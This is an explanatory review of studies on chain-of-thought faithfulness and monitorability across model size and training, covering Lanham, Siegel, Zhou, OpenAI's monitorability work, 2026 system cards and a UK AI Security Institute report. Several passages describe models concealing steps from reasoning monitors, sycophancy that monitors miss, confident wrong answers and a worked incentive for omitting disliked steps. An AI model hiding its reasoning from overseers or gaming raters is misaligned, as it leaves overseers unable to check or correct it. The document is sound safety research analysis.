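Accuracy accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the corrected rate, compared with 2.5 per cent for the original rate, and the study concludes that the measure may be of little use for judging faithfulness. Part of the correlation with accuracy is built into the formula. A model that knows every answer picks the right option wherever it is placed. With four options, a random shuffle leaves the right one at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so for such a model the denominator is about 0.25 and the corrected rate can reach 4. A model that learns more facts will therefore look less faithful after the correction, even if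 its explanations haven't changed.

Neither version can show that large models give worse explanations. The Llama 2 result supports the weaker claim that larger models depend less on written reasoning when they are able to answer the questions.

### Larger models report more of what influenced them

By contrast, Siegel, Heess and others (2025) found that larger models were consistently more faithful, as measured by the correlation between how much words inserted into a question influenced a model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned them. They tested 62 models from eight families, using the same kind of score as the training experiments on self-explanation.

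This is consistent with Lanham's result, because a large model may be able to answer a question without its reasoning and still be better at naming the word that changed its answer. Siegel's test is more relevant for a reader who wants to know what influenced the model.

The study included base models and instruction-tuned versions, so it provides some evidence about the effects of training as well as size. The differences it found between their explanations often came from length. A model that writes more will mention more of the words that affected its answer, but also more of those that didn't. Suppose that half the inserted words affect the answer, and that a terse model mentions 40 per cent of the influential words and 10 per cent of the others, while a wordy model mentions 90 and 60 per cent. The correlation between a word's influence and its being mentioned is about 0.35 for both models.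 The wordy model mentions more than twice as many of the real influences, but they are harder to pick out because it also mentions more irrelevant words.

Once they took this trade-off into account, Siegel and his co-authors found little evidence that tuned models did better than base models of similar size. Tuning didn't clearly make models worse on this test either. "Tuned" covers whatever each developer did after pretraining, which could include supervised training, preference optimisation or both. Raters also wouldn't mind a model being influenced by an extra adjective in a question. The theory of concealment predicts little change for harmless influences like this, so the result leaves open whether larger models are worse at disclosing influences that raters object to.

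### From no answer to a wrong answer

The study most often cited for the claim that bigger and better-trained models are less trustworthy is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and others published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as transforming information. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not giving an answer).

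Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the questions that earlier models had avoided now got plausible wrong answers. The researchers expressed this as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant),

which is the share of failures that take the form of a wrong answer. For several of the tuned models it was above 60 per cent. The models also continued to fail on some easy questions while succeeding on harder ones, so a user couldn't find a level of difficulty below which the answers were safe.

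The share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoided questions can rise sharply even when each answer is about as reliable as before. Suppose an early model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one gets 60 right, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The share rises from 29 to 95 per cent, but the error rate among questions answered barely changes, from 40 to 39 per cent. The user still gets nearly twice as many wrong answers, and loses the warning that an avoided question used to give.

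A base model's avoidance may not have been a useful warning. The model can avoid a question by writing more questions after it, which doesn't show that it recognised the limits of its knowledge. Some of the fall in avoidance is therefore what we would expect from teaching a model to answer when asked.

Zhou and his co-authors also had people check the models' answers. According to *Nature*'s news coverage, participants accepted wrong answers as right roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the time, on both easy and hard questions. This is a measure of legibility, and the result for easy questions is worrying because people are most likely to rely on a model without checking when the question looks easy. But the figure doesn't measure how that rate changed, so it doesn't show that training had made the errors harder to spot.

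The study varied both size and training, and it called all training after pretraining "shaping up". For BLOOM, this meant instruction tuning on a collection of tasks, and for the Llama 2 chat models it meant supervised training and RLHF. Successive GPT models differed in nearly everything. The fall in avoidance can't be attributed to preference optimisation, because it also appears in models trained without it.

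A 2025 paper from OpenAI, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests another cause. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right beats saying "I don't know", and developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The paper proposes subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and a model that is right with probability p expects

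p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

from answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75.

OpenAI's figures for two of its small reasoning models show how much this can vary between models of similar ability. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the models couldn't search the web.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of failures that are wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
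| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

Zhou's warning applies much less to the newer model than to the older one. The newer model is nearly as accurate, but it declines to answer about half the time and makes about a third as many errors. So the shift from avoidance to confident error was not an inevitable result of progress, and developers can reverse it. However, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, and the comparison doesn't show whether people are any better at noticing those errors.

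### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Models that write thousands of words before answering give an overseer much more to read than the four-sentence chains of thought in Lanham's study. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) is the largest study so far of whether monitors can use that text. It reports g-mean² scores from 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments, and looks separately at how long a model reasons, how much reinforcement learning it has had, and how large it is.

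Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The researchers kept the model the same and varied its reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes before it answers, so differences in training don't explain the result. In almost every setting, reading the model's reasoning was also much more effective than reading only its actions and final answers.

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then stayed roughly level. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't materially reduce monitorability, though it notes that it studied only two runs and that much larger ones might. The finding is evidence against a simple version of the worry about outcome-based training. It provides little evidence about preference optimisation, because OpenAI compared earlier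 and later points in the same run, not runs with and without a reward for approval.

To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. They then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. This let them compare models of different sizes at the same level of capability.

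They expected larger models to be harder to monitor when models are compared at equal computation. The computation needed to generate text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens therefore uses about as much computation as one with 10 billion parameters that writes 10,000. The larger model does more of its work inside the network rather than in written text, so a monitor gets a tenth as much text to check.

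In general, a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model must give up a little capability or pay for more computing power, and users may have to wait longer for an answer. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax, which resembles the legibility tax in the prover-verifier game.

This comparison of sizes is better controlled than Lanham's because it matched the models on capability and gave them all the same further training. However, the group trained each model only once, so chance might explain why the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the rest. The capability tests were also close to the training tasks, so the trade-off could look different on other work. The further training that OpenAI describes for this family rewarded performance on mathematics, science and programming,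 so monitorability fell at larger sizes without raters' approval being the training target. The same trend in commercial models is therefore not enough to show that preference optimisation caused it.

The study's Scruples evaluation tests whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning that the model is being sycophantic. Monitorability was very low on this evaluation, even though the models did well on most of the others. Raters seem most likely to have encouraged sycophancy, so a good overall score can hide a weakness in the area where preference training is most likely to cause problems.

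The researchers also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI takes this to mean that models are less forthcoming with the user than in their chains of thought. One would expect this if raters judge the reply and nobody judges the reasoning, but the study can't confirm that explanation because it didn't compare models trained with and without raters.

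### What the 2026 system cards add

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues said that OpenAI would include monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on monitoring chains of thought. The company also retroactively added results for o3 and three versions of GPT-5. Outsiders can now compare results on the same set of tests across releases.

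In the most important comparison so far, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage from the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. When Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

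The same model behaved better by other measures. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Better behaviour shouldn't lower g-mean² by itself, but it leaves fewer cases to calculate the score from, which makes the estimate noisier. The improvement in behaviour may also be smaller than it looks. If the flagging system relied partly on the model's reasoning, less revealing reasoning would itself have reduced the number of flags.

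This compares two finished products that differ in many ways. OpenAI says its alignment work alone ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to how it graded responses in reinforcement learning. Any of this work, or the rise in general capability, could have caused the decline. Like the GPT-4o update of 2025, a drop between Sol and Astra doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

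The card also reports that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol can. Six months earlier, reasoning models had seemed poor at this, which was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that control increased with model size but decreased with more post-training and longer reasoning. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could increase it. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which kinds of post-training each group meant. Both indicate that control depends on more than model size, so developers' training choices may matter.

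A model that can leave a topic out of its reasoning when told to won't necessarily do so unprompted. Without that control, though, a model is unlikely to learn to conceal things in its reasoning, even if raters reward it for doing so.

### Solving hard problems without written working

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which includes evidence on how much models can do without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make models monitorable across the institute's pre-release tests. They concluded that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

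Researchers had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. They rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long it would take a student who is good at competition mathematics. Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best of the models tested earlier had reached only about 6 minutes.

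Models' reliance on written reasoning has changed a lot since 2023. The 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham tested got 28 per cent of its algebra word problems right without writing out its reasoning, and adding a row of dots in place of the reasoning didn't help. Models then mostly had to write down the steps of a long problem to solve it, and what they wrote gave some indication of how they were solving it.

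To produce each token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it writes something. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps, each dependent on the one before, and a model can do only 3 of them without writing. It must then write at least three intermediate results, after steps 3, 6 and 9, which a reader can check against each other and against the answer. A model that can do all 12 steps internally doesn't have to write any of them. It may still produce a full derivation, but the answer no longer depends on that derivation being a true record of how the model reached it.

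When a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, its explanation is less closely tied to its computation, but some connection remains. The model may not usually solve problems this way, and it still needs to write out its reasoning for those it can't solve otherwise. Longer tasks, such as a day's work on a large program, presumably involve many more steps than a competition problem. However, models are becoming able to solve harder problems without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that researchers are also exploring architectures that would let a model reason for longer in its internal states, which would extend this ability further.

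The institute's result is not evidence that preference optimisation caused the improvement, because the researchers compared finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training. Given what Pachocki and colleagues found, better pretraining or a new architecture could explain it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* even suggests that the older recipe of pretraining followed by RLHF had an advantage, because people had written or judged nearly all the text that shaped the model. Outcome-based reinforcement learning lacks that connection to human readers.

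A model's ability to reason without writing could still change the effect of preference optimisation, even if raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose that developers reward a correct answer with 4 points, and that raters who can see the reasoning add 1 point if it leaves out a step they would dislike, such as consulting the forbidden booklet. If the model needs to write that step, leaving it out might cut its accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. It would then lose an average of 1.2 points to gain 1, so training favours writing the step. If the model can do the step silently, accuracy might fall only to 75 per cent. It would then lose an average of 0.2 points to gain 1, so training favours leaving the step out.

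The strong claim could come true in this way, though none of these studies tested it. The mechanism works directly only if raters or reward models have access to the reasoning.

The institute's other result on written reasoning suggests that models are getting better at leaving things out of it. Taylor and colleagues asked models to omit specified content from their reasoning while working on a problem. Recent models managed this more often than earlier ones, as 凤凰网 reports, but still had difficulty doing so consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The researchers give no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without being told to.
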